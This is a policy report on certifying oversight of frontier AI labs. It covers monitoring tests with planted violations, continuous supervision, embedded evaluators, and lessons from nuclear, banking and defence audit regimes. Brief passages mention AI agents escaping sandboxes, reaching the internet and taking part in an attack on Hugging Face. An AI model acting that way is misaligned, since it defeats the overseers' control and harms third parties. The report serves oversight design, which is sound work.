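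Larkmoor's choice of what to show matters even more. The inspectors drew their sample from the job list, which omitted the security team's servers, so no sample from it, however large, could have found them. Only the chip count revealed these servers, which had run about 70,000 sessions without central logs. Counting those sessions, about 2.8 percent of the quarter's sessions went unlogged, nearly three times the limit that the sample seemed to support.

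A lab can also improve its results by scheduling the tests for a quiet week or putting its best people on the monitoring desk. The inspectors should therefore choose the dates and keep them secret.

Under SAFE-AI's example deadlines, a lab gets 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. The inspectors treat the unlogged servers as a critical failure. Larkmoor reconnects them on 14 November, and the inspectors return six days later to check.

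### What the certificate would state

SAFE-AI has no certificate, but other schemes designed by Mitch and colleagues have some features of one. One, for companies that supply the federal government, grants an authorisation for a set period, such as two years. Another, run by industry, lists certified models in a public registry. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state the audit's scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the assurance level, and the auditor's conclusions and reservations. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

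Larkmoor's public certificate might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Security and oversight of two training clusters, internal coding agents and the security team's test servers. No finding on the safety of any model. |
| Dates | Records from 1 July to 30 September 2028; site visit 9–20 October; repeat check 20 November; issue date 1 December 2028 |
| Assurance | AAL-2. The inspectors assumed that Larkmoor was not deliberately deceiving them. |
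| Results | Complete logs for 300 of 300 sampled sessions; alerts for 300 of 300 planted actions, of 10 kinds |
| Exceptions | About 70,000 sessions ran without central logs before 14 November. An outside vendor's test range is not covered, because the vendor refused entry; Larkmoor has stopped using it for covered models. |
| Expiry | 30 November 2029, or earlier if Larkmoor breaks a condition in the annex |

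The scope entry should prevent Larkmoor from advertising the certificate as approval of its products. The dates matter because the sample covers only one quarter, and someone reading the certificate the following summer should know how old the evidence is. Larkmoor will probably fight hardest over the exceptions. The agency can keep their technical details secret, but it should disclose that each one exists. Otherwise customers and other regulators would assume that the inspectors had seen the vendor's test range. The certificate should expire automatically on its expiry date, so that a lab can't extend it by delaying the next inspection.

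## Could a certificate stay valid while the lab keeps changing?

By the time a customer reads Larkmoor's certificate, the lab will have trained new versions of its models, given its agents new permissions and set them new tasks. Some of the systems the inspectors checked may no longer exist.

Real labs change at least this fast. An inspector's approval of OpenAI's shared package service on 1 July would have been out of date a week later, because the security team had rebuilt it. The pace is also increasing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. If it is right, a twelve-month certificate for Anthropic now covers about as much change as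 a two-year certificate would have in 2025.

An agency could reinspect the lab at fixed intervals or whenever it makes a big enough change, or the agency could keep a team assigned to the lab at all times.

### Fixed renewal

Fixed renewal is the simplest option. The lab can plan for it, the agency can budget for it, and anyone can tell from the expiry date whether a certificate is current. But many problems can develop at the lab between inspections.

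At OpenAI, an agent left the first stray note on 12 May, 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An annual inspection, on a date unrelated to these events, would have about a 16 percent chance (60/365) of falling within those 60 days. Quarterly inspections would raise the chance to about 66 percent at roughly four times the cost, and the inspectors would still have to find the note.

### Which changes should count?

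Under the second option, the agency defines in advance which changes are "material". A lab that makes such a change has to tell the agency, which then re-inspects the affected part of the pipeline. The examples below do not come from any law or bill.

| Part of the pipeline | Should trigger re-inspection | Should only go in a change log |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A model in a higher danger tier starts using tools inside the lab | The lab saves a new version from the same training run, in the same sandbox |
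| Agents' permissions | Agents gain the power to edit training code or monitoring software | An agent can read one more folder of published papers |
| Network | Sandboxes can reach a service that they couldn't reach before | The lab patches a service that inspectors have already checked |
| Monitoring | The lab stops monitoring a category of work, or replaces the monitor | The lab adjusts a detector, which then passes the same test with planted violations |
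| Weights | The lab copies weights to a new cluster or another company's machines | The lab adds chips to a certified cluster under the same access rules |
| Training tasks | The lab starts rewarding agents for breaking into computers | The lab adds coding exercises of a kind already inspected |

The line between the last two columns is hard to draw well. If a lab made one material change a month and each re-inspection took two weeks, inspectors would be at the lab for nearly half the year. If too few changes require re-inspection, small ones can add up, as when an agent gains one harmless-looking permission after another until it has an administrator's rights. The agency could set a cumulative limit, such as a re-inspection after every 50 logged changes to agents' permissions. It should also let a lab make urgent security repairs first and be inspected afterwards, so that the rule doesn't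 give the lab a reason to delay them.

A bigger problem is that a lab can report only the changes it knows about. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decided to give agents a route to the internet, so neither company would have had a change to report. The triggers should therefore include both the lab's own decisions and events such as a sandbox escape or a missed deadline for answering an alert. Staff would still have to recognise an escape, though.

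### Continuous supervision

A standing team doesn't have to wait for a report. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a combination of two powers. Officials can gather non-public information by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at all levels, and they have discretion over how to respond. They might give informal advice, require a change, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

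The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. A lab would need to accept the supervisors before starting these activities, but it would not need to pass a test. Wills expects supervisors to learn of new capabilities before the lab announces them, and to see how the lab uses AI tools in its own research.

He doesn't recommend this for most industries. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts supervision only if no other kind of regulation can meet the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can actually achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the least certain. Nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged, and bank supervisors have standard measures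 of how much a bank could lose, but AI has no equivalent. Supporters reply that the lack of such measures favours flexible judgement over fixed rules. That is true up to a point, but an official who can't measure a danger will also find it harder to justify stopping a lab's work.

The most intensive form is dedicated continuous supervision, in which the agency gives each company its own team. Because the team may ask for anything, a lab can't prepare for it as easily as it can learn to satisfy a standard report. The team also has time to learn how a complicated company works, and it is there when danger rises between scheduled visits, as it can when a lab starts using a new model internally. This is expensive, so it makes sense only where a failure could do great harm and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions for now.

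Software could continuously track data from the lab, such as the number of unmonitored jobs and how long staff take to open alerts. The team would read regular reports and meet managers and researchers. A few times a year it would study one subject in depth, perhaps by repeating a safety test that had a surprising result or reading a model's raw reasoning. Most of the time it would check how well the lab manages its risks rather than manage them itself.

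### Bank teams and resident inspectors

The US Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks in this way. In 2014 it had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The teams spend most of their time on reports that the banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also meet people from the board down to individual specialists, and may ask how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. Each year they plan which subjects to examine closely.

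Bank supervisors mainly assess a bank's own methods of finding and managing risk, and check the underlying data when a question is important or an answer looks misleading. A speech published by the Bank for International Settlements describes a similar role as "meta-regulation", in which the supervisor uses a firm's own managers and systems to make it follow the rules.

These officials have a lot of discretion. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should aim to make banks. Removing all risk would drastically restrict lending, so supervisors have had to decide for themselves which practices to curb. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, treats the choice between clear rules and official discretion as a basic tension in American economic government. A written standard for a pipeline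 certificate would leave an AI supervisor less discretion than bank supervisors have, at least over things that inspectors can measure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead bases resident inspectors in their own offices at power plants. Federal rules have long given them the same access as regular plant employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Being there matters because much of the evidence is physical. A puddle under a pipe or a propped-open fire door may never appear in a report.

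A bank's loans and trades already exist as records, so a team can examine most of them remotely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, tends to station examiners permanently at large banks, while British supervisors tend not to.

An AI lab is more like a bank in this respect, because its logs, permissions and alerts are data that officials could read over a secure link. They would still need to visit to check the buildings, and any work on the weights should happen at the lab, because a copy in a government office could also be stolen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, goes further in a fictional scenario where a standing federal team of 10 to 12 people moves into a company that isn't allowed to refuse.

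A standing team could also keep a certificate up to date. Suppose that in March 2029 Larkmoor connects its sandboxes to a new store of saved web pages. The supervisors see the connection in the network feed on Tuesday, and the certificate's status in the public register changes from "valid" to "under review". On Thursday inspectors try to reach the internet through the store and fail. The status returns to "valid" the following week, without a repeat inspection of the other systems.

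### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No government appears to have placed a standing team inside a frontier lab. The nearest existing arrangements are private and voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He cited the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what other companies did.

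Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers. Anthropic could remove sensitive details from their findings, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

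Anthropic moved first, naming Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator on 18 September. It conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access.

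OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the Apollo team at OpenAI. The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

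| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to what its study of whether models subvert their controls needs |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
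| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must know before anyone else has a substantive conversation |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would cover less than METR had proposed.

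In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo's terms support him, since they require evaluators to get approval before talking to a colleague, which few employees have to do. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

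Labs invite and choose these evaluators, who can't compel a lab to do anything. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. A legal mandate could make their role closer to supervision.

### Decisions the team never hears about

A lab can give a team thousands of documents and still make an important decision in a conversation that none of them record. Financial firms forbid staff to discuss work on personal email or messaging services, partly so that supervisors can read work discussions later, but two traders can still talk privately in person.

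OpenAI's evaluators have access to less information than a bank examiner. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of the four evaluating organisations can talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. These requests would help evaluators answer a question they already have, but wouldn't alert them to a decision they had never heard of.

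Staff may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious.

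Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the labs have also considered having their own employees watch the evaluators. The labs fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, which is reasonable when the same organisation evaluates competing companies. But an engineer with doubts about a training run is unlikely to raise them with an evaluator while another employee is watching.

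A law could give an official team the right to read internal channels and interview anyone in private, and could protect staff who answer its questions. A ban on announcing inspectors' presence, like the NRC's, would also help. These measures would not uncover every private conversation, but they would make hiding a decision riskier, because a lab caught doing so could expect much closer attention afterwards.

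### When the team starts to think like the company

People who spend years supervising a company can come to see its problems the way its managers do, and they may hope to work there. Both are forms of regulatory capture. Supervision is more exposed to them than routine inspection because supervisors have more discretion and do much of their work in confidence. Wills considers the danger especially serious where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI labs can.

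Private evaluators face similar pressures. METR has acknowledged that when it drafted the Hugging Face report, it was influenced by its wish not to discourage labs from inviting outsiders. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic when it became an evaluator, and that Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded teams should have no significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Leicht thinks that capture is a much bigger problem while labs can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that evaluators could be tougher once the government required their presence.

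Banking and nuclear regulators have tried several remedies. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. It also suggests outside reviews of their work and a devil's advocate on the team. The NRC has traditionally limited an inspector to about seven years at one plant.

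The results are mixed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Comptroller's office could do more to address the risk of capture. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix known problems quickly enough. Tarullo notes that many people blamed supervision that spring. The case shows that access to information is of limited use if officials hesitate to act on it, although the bank wasn't one of the eight with the largest teams and slow action doesn't prove capture.

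Resident inspectors have missed problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor. The damage had built up over several years, even though the plant had resident inspectors.

Some of the remedies would need to change for AI. Five years is far too long between rotations, because an official who joined a lab's team in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would stay until December 2026. Moving everyone each year would lose the knowledge that justifies having a team. Replacing a third of the team every year might be a reasonable compromise.

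After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that supervisors had studied banks one by one and missed dangers that spread between them. Supervisors responded with stress tests and more "horizontal" examinations, which check the same subject at several banks. Comparing banks this way also makes it easier to notice when one bank's supervisory team has become lenient. An AI agency could use the same small group of testers to measure, in the same month, how long every lab takes to carry out a stop order. If one lab took ten minutes and the others took under one, the agency's standing team at that lab would have to explain why it had not raised the problem.

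The agency could also have inspectors who had never worked at that lab decide whether to renew or suspend the certificate, while the standing team watched for changes and passed on its evidence. These inspectors would be less likely to sympathise with the lab's managers, but they would depend on the team to tell them where to look, and could miss the same problems.

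## How do existing security audit regimes compare?

Governments and industries already check private companies' security in fields from card payments to anthrax research. In some regimes, the company under review picks both the scope and the auditor, while in others officials decide both and can close the site. Mitch and colleagues studied seven of the ten regimes in this table.

| Regime and status | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Attacks or documents? | What failure costs |
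|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 reports (in use) | An accountants' institute sets criteria; the company writes its own controls | Accounting firm | The company | Documents, interviews and samples of records | A critical opinion that may put off customers |
| ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (in use) | International standards bodies | Accredited certification firm | The company | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Loss of the certificate |
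| PCI DSS, for payment cards (in force by contract) | A council that the card companies founded | Private assessors; many smaller firms assess themselves | The company | Both: scans and penetration tests | Charges passed on by banks; at worst, no more card payments |
| FedRAMP, for federal cloud services (in force, under redesign) | Federal government | Accredited private assessor, then officials | The cloud provider | Both: scans and penetration tests | Loss of federal customers |
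| CMMC, for defence contractors (self-assessment in force; private certification suspended in July 2026) | Defense Department | The company, a private assessor or a government centre | The company, except at the government centre | Mostly documents, interviews and checks of settings | Lost contracts; lawsuits over false claims |
| Nuclear plant security (in force, rules under revision) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's inspectors | Mostly the plants, through fees | Both: includes mock armed attacks | Fines, or loss of the licence |
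| CFATS, for chemical plants (lapsed in 2023) | Homeland Security Department | Federal inspectors | Taxpayers | Security plans and site visits | Fines and closure orders, until the lapse |
| Electricity grid standards (in force) | An industry body, with federal approval | The industry body and its regional branches | Electricity customers, through charges | Mostly documents and site visits | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day |
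| HIPAA, for health data (in force) | Health Department | The department's civil rights office | Mostly taxpayers | Mostly documents, often after a breach | Fines and public listing; at worst, prison |
| Federal Select Agent Program, for dangerous germs and toxins (in force) | Health and Agriculture Departments | Their inspectors; the FBI checks staff | Taxpayers | Documents and site visits | Loss of registration; fines or prison |

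Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which approach gives the best security, so the table has no column for how secure the companies became. They also don't present any of the regimes as a best practice, since some features may reflect political compromises.

Failures are better documented, mostly by government auditors and outside researchers. Their findings help show how a regime can go wrong, but they are a poor way to rank regimes, because one with many published failures may simply have had more people examining it.

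### The certificates labs already hold

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates on their public trust pages. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had also obtained certification to ISO 42001, the newest of these and the only one written for AI.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data and the systems it runs for them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes criteria in five areas, and only security is compulsory. The company describes the system it wants the accountant to examine, decides which other areas to add, and writes its own controls, such as "managers review access rights every quarter". In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are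 well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over several months, for instance by asking to see the records of two quarterly reviews.

ISO 27001 certifies a management system, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to identify its security risks, choose measures against them and check the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any out. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to developing and using AI, and requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society. Certification firms normally issue both certificates for three years and visit every year. The organisation decides what the certified system covers.

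These documents are worth having. A Type 2 report, for example, is decent evidence that a company closes the accounts of people who leave. But all three would leave large gaps if used to audit a research pipeline. The SOC 2 criteria are broad enough that a lab could probably satisfy its auditor without any rule on which services a sandbox may contact. ISO 27001 starts from the company's own risk assessment, so if a lab had not listed its own agents as a threat, the auditor might never ask about them. An ISO 42001 auditor would ask about AI risks, but would mainly check that the lab has a process for assessing them. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or require anyone to try to break out of a sandbox.

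The boundary is an even bigger problem. Customers ask for these documents to find out whether their own data is safe, so companies tend to draw the boundary around their products. OpenAI has described its SOC 2 report as covering the business versions of ChatGPT and the interface other companies' software uses to access its models. A report with that scope could be completely accurate and still leave out the clusters where the July agents ran. Gomez and colleagues conclude that current external assurance still largely leaves out the risks of using frontier models internally before release.

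The certificates also make labs look more alike than they are, since two labs could hold the same certificate and protect their weights in quite different ways. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least half a dozen different standards and guides.

An agency could still save time by accepting a recent Type 2 report as evidence on routine matters, such as the accounts of departed staff, if the report covered the right systems. It could then send its inspectors to the sandboxes. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT and security audit skills to transfer well to checks of logging, access and monitoring, so the accountants' methods may be more useful to an agency than their current reports.

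### Card payments and government clouds

One careless shop can leak card numbers that criminals use worldwide. Mitch and colleagues describe this as a weak-link problem, and it led the card industry to write its own standard, PCI DSS, without waiting for a law. Companies that handle card data agree by contract to its 12 main requirements. The rules cover, for example, who can reach the network and how a company maps the flow of card data. They can be very detailed because shops, banks and payment processors hold similar data in similar ways. A company that can't follow a rule as written may use another measure if it shows that it achieves the same objective.

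Part of the checking is automatic. Approved firms scan a merchant's systems over the internet for known flaws, usually every quarter, and a merchant with a serious flaw should fail. In a study cited by Mitch and colleagues, Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested six scanning services on a fake online shop they had built with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off. None fully followed the card industry's scanning rules, and some certified the shop while major flaws remained.

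The problem was faulty scanners, not the written standard, and a bank that relied on the certificate had no easy way of knowing. The merchant also chooses and pays the scanning firm, which gives the firm little reason to be strict, although the study doesn't show that this caused the misses. An AI agency that plants violations to test labs' monitors should test its own automatic checks the same way and publish how many violations they catch.

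Cloud companies need authorisation from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to sell services to federal agencies. A service falls into a low, moderate or high tier depending on how much damage a breach could do, and services that hold law enforcement or health records face the strictest rules. The provider hires an accredited assessor and keeps scanning its systems after the service is authorised.

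The programme couldn't keep up as the number of applicants grew. Mitch and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some agencies responded to the delays by using cloud services that had no authorisation. Despite the programme's strict rules, some government data therefore ended up on services that nobody had checked. In March 2025 the government began to redesign the programme as FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and is meant to shorten the wait.

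An AI agency with five to ten labs to certify could easily build up a backlog of changes to review, even though a backlog of applicants is unlikely. If a lab had to wait four months for someone to inspect a new cluster, it would be tempted to run the work on an old one that was never designed for it, or to describe the new cluster as a minor extension. The agency could reduce the temptation by promising a decision within, say, 15 working days and publishing how often it met that deadline.

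One of the schemes designed by Mitch and colleagues would extend FedRAMP directly to AI developers, with the General Services Administration in charge. This would be much easier than setting up a new regulator, because it needs a change in federal purchasing policy, not an act of Congress. But it would bind only labs that want to sell to the government. Very strict requirements might lead some of them to give up that business, so the requirements would probably have to be weaker.

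### The defence certificate that stalled

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the best recent example of a government trying to replace companies' promises with outside checks. It applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information, such as engineering drawings.

The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently follow basic rules, such as requiring multifactor authentication. Health regulators likewise relied mainly on self-assessments in HIPAA's early years. When they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. Mitch and colleagues conclude that even well-meaning organisations may fall short without independent verification. This is probably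 the best-supported lesson in their study, and it counts against any AI scheme that relies on labs' own reports.

The department announced CMMC in 2020. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, it reviewed the programme in 2021, then redesigned it, cutting five levels to three and letting many contractors assess themselves. Several years of rulemaking followed, and the requirements began to appear in contracts in late 2025. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the first phase required self-assessments. From 10 November 2026, the second phase would have required many Level 2 contractors to be certified by accredited private firms. In the third, a government centre would have assessed the most sensitive work, at Level 3.

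On 13 July 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase before it began and ordered a 60-day review. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" as the reason and states that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors still have to protect the data and assess themselves, and the government will carry out some assessments itself. A memo of 3 September then required contracting officers to remove the private assessments from existing contracts as well. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. The pause was still in place when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November. Private assessments, the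 programme's main outside check, are still not a general requirement six years after the department announced it.

MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* cites government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The estimates cover different groups of companies, so the difference between them isn't the price of an assessor. But the second figure suggests that much of the expense comes from meeting the standard, which contractors must still do. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

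There may not have been enough assessors anyway. Coalfire Federal's *The CMMC Capacity Crunch Has Quietly Started* counts fewer than 600 certified assessors and cites estimates that the programme will need 2,000 to 3,000. These figures deserve some caution, because Coalfire sells services to contractors that need certification and has an interest in making them hurry. But even if the need were half as large, the department would have made certificates compulsory before there were enough assessors to issue them.

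Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also doubts that certification measures the right thing. She said in September that compliance is "a point in time check" and isn't the same as security. She is right about the certificate, but the same is true of the self-assessments the department kept, which have a worse record.

Some contractors are still pursuing certification without the requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a survey in which 78 percent of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23 percent of the prime contractors, which hire the others as suppliers, were relaxing their demands. The survey comes from Redspin, another company that assesses contractors for CMMC, and its respondents may care more about certification than most contractors do. If the pattern is real,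 large customers can sustain demand for a certificate after the government stops requiring it. Banks or hospitals that buy AI services might likewise ask for a pipeline certificate, although they would have less reason to care about a lab's research clusters than about the product they use.

Contractors that assess their own security can also face heavy costs if their assessments are wrong. On 3 November the Justice Department announced that two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle claims that they billed the government while knowing that they did not meet its security rules. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the government alleged missing security plans over long periods and inaccurate assessments, but did not point to any actual breach. This liability gives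 contractors some reason to assess themselves accurately, but enforcement can take years. The alleged failures began in January 2018, nearly nine years before the settlement.

The cost objection is weak for frontier labs. Even $593,800 is about 0.06 percent of the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustrative threshold. A pipeline inspection would cost more than a CMMC assessment, but it would have to cost many times more to be a significant expense for a lab of that size.

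Witnesses at the November hearing complained that the government marks its sensitive information inconsistently, so companies secure whole packages of data to protect a small part. One witness said the task force itself saw clearer marking as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. An AI rule that required labs to protect "sensitive research" would risk the same confusion. A better rule would list what needs protection, such as the weights of models above a stated capability, the code that trains them, and the credentials that give access to either.

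### Reactors, chemical plants, the grid and hospitals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than any other regime in the table in testing whether security works. At least once every three years, it stages mock attacks on each nuclear power plant. The attackers carry weapons fitted with lasers instead of live ammunition, and try to reach and "destroy" equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. A largely secret document, the design basis threat, sets out how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat, what weapons they have and how much help they get from an insider.

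A plant can comply with every rule on fences and patrols and still lose one of these mock attacks, which is a good reason to hold them. But the plant gets weeks of notice, partly because it needs a second group of guards to protect the reactor during the exercise, so the results probably show its guards at their best.

The choice of attackers matters too. In 2004 the GAO pointed out that the company the industry had picked to supply the attackers also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. At those plants, the company would be testing its own staff and would look better if its attackers lost.

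The NRC also collects performance figures from plants, concentrates its inspections on those with repeated or serious problems, and publishes its enforcement actions. It can suspend or revoke a plant's licence. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules and reduce unnecessary burdens, so the exercises may change.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were gentler. They covered only sites with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals, and federal staff helped each site plan how to meet the programme's broad objectives.

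The programme's objectives became dated, even though flexible objectives should last longer than detailed rules. In 2020 the GAO found that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for the programme in more than ten years, and that some sites considered the guidance irrelevant to them. In 2023 the law behind the programme expired without a replacement, and the department lost its power to enforce the standards. Nobody had decided that the sites were now safe, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one.

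Ten years without an update would be far too long in AI, where guidance on sandboxes could be obsolete in a few months. A law could require the agency to revise its technical rules at least twice a year, and could keep the old rules in force if the agency missed a deadline. Congress should avoid putting an expiry date on the agency's basic powers. Expiry dates are popular for new technology because they are meant to make lawmakers review the rules, but CFATS shows that lawmakers may not do so in time.

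The electricity industry wrote its own rules for decades. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Utilities responded by setting up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which wrote voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the corporation couldn't force them to. It eventually lobbied for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The corporation still drafts the standards, but federal regulators must approve them, and companies that break them face fines.

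The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could become part of a public regime in the same way, with the government approving and enforcing the rules it drafts. The grid's record suggests that those drafts would need close review. In 2019 the GAO found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that NIST recommends. Compulsory standards also came only after 40 years of voluntary ones and several blackouts.

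The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers far more organisations than its investigators can visit. It applies to more than a million doctors, hospitals, insurers and related businesses. According to figures that Mitch and colleagues cite, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and was down to 60 at one point, or fewer than one per 16,000 organisations, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.

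In practice, the office that enforces HIPAA mostly responds to complaints and breaches, though it also conducts some audits. The Health Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that these audits had covered only 8 of the law's 180 requirements and none of its technical safeguards. The office also lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on a public website, known in the industry as the "wall of shame". This probably has some effect on hospitals, which need patients' trust, but a breach is listed only after the data has been exposed.

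An AI agency with 60 inspectors and ten labs to oversee would have six inspectors per lab, so it would not need to pick labs at random or wait for a breach before inspecting. It could still repeat the mistake of inspecting only the few requirements that are easiest to check. A certificate should therefore list every requirement in the standard and state which ones the inspectors tested.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous germs

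Unlike these regimes, the Federal Select Agent Program was designed for research, where the aim is to do something new. It regulates laboratories that hold any of several dozen germs and toxins, including ricin, the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the program, which Congress strengthened after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001.

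A laboratory has to register before it can hold a listed germ, and inspectors normally visit before work starts and at least every three years afterwards. The registration specifies the germs, the rooms and the people. The FBI checks everyone with access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and the check is valid for three years. For the most dangerous germs, the laboratory also has to keep assessing whether its staff are suitable, because someone with a clean record may since have become desperate or angry.

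Most experiments need no special permission, but a laboratory must get approval before certain risky ones, such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. It must also amend its registration before it adds a new germ or room, and report any theft, loss or release immediately.

The programme can halt a laboratory's research. In July 2019, although no outbreak had occurred, the CDC suspended research with listed germs at the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, after finding problems, including with its system for decontaminating waste water. The laboratory did not return to full operation until the following spring.

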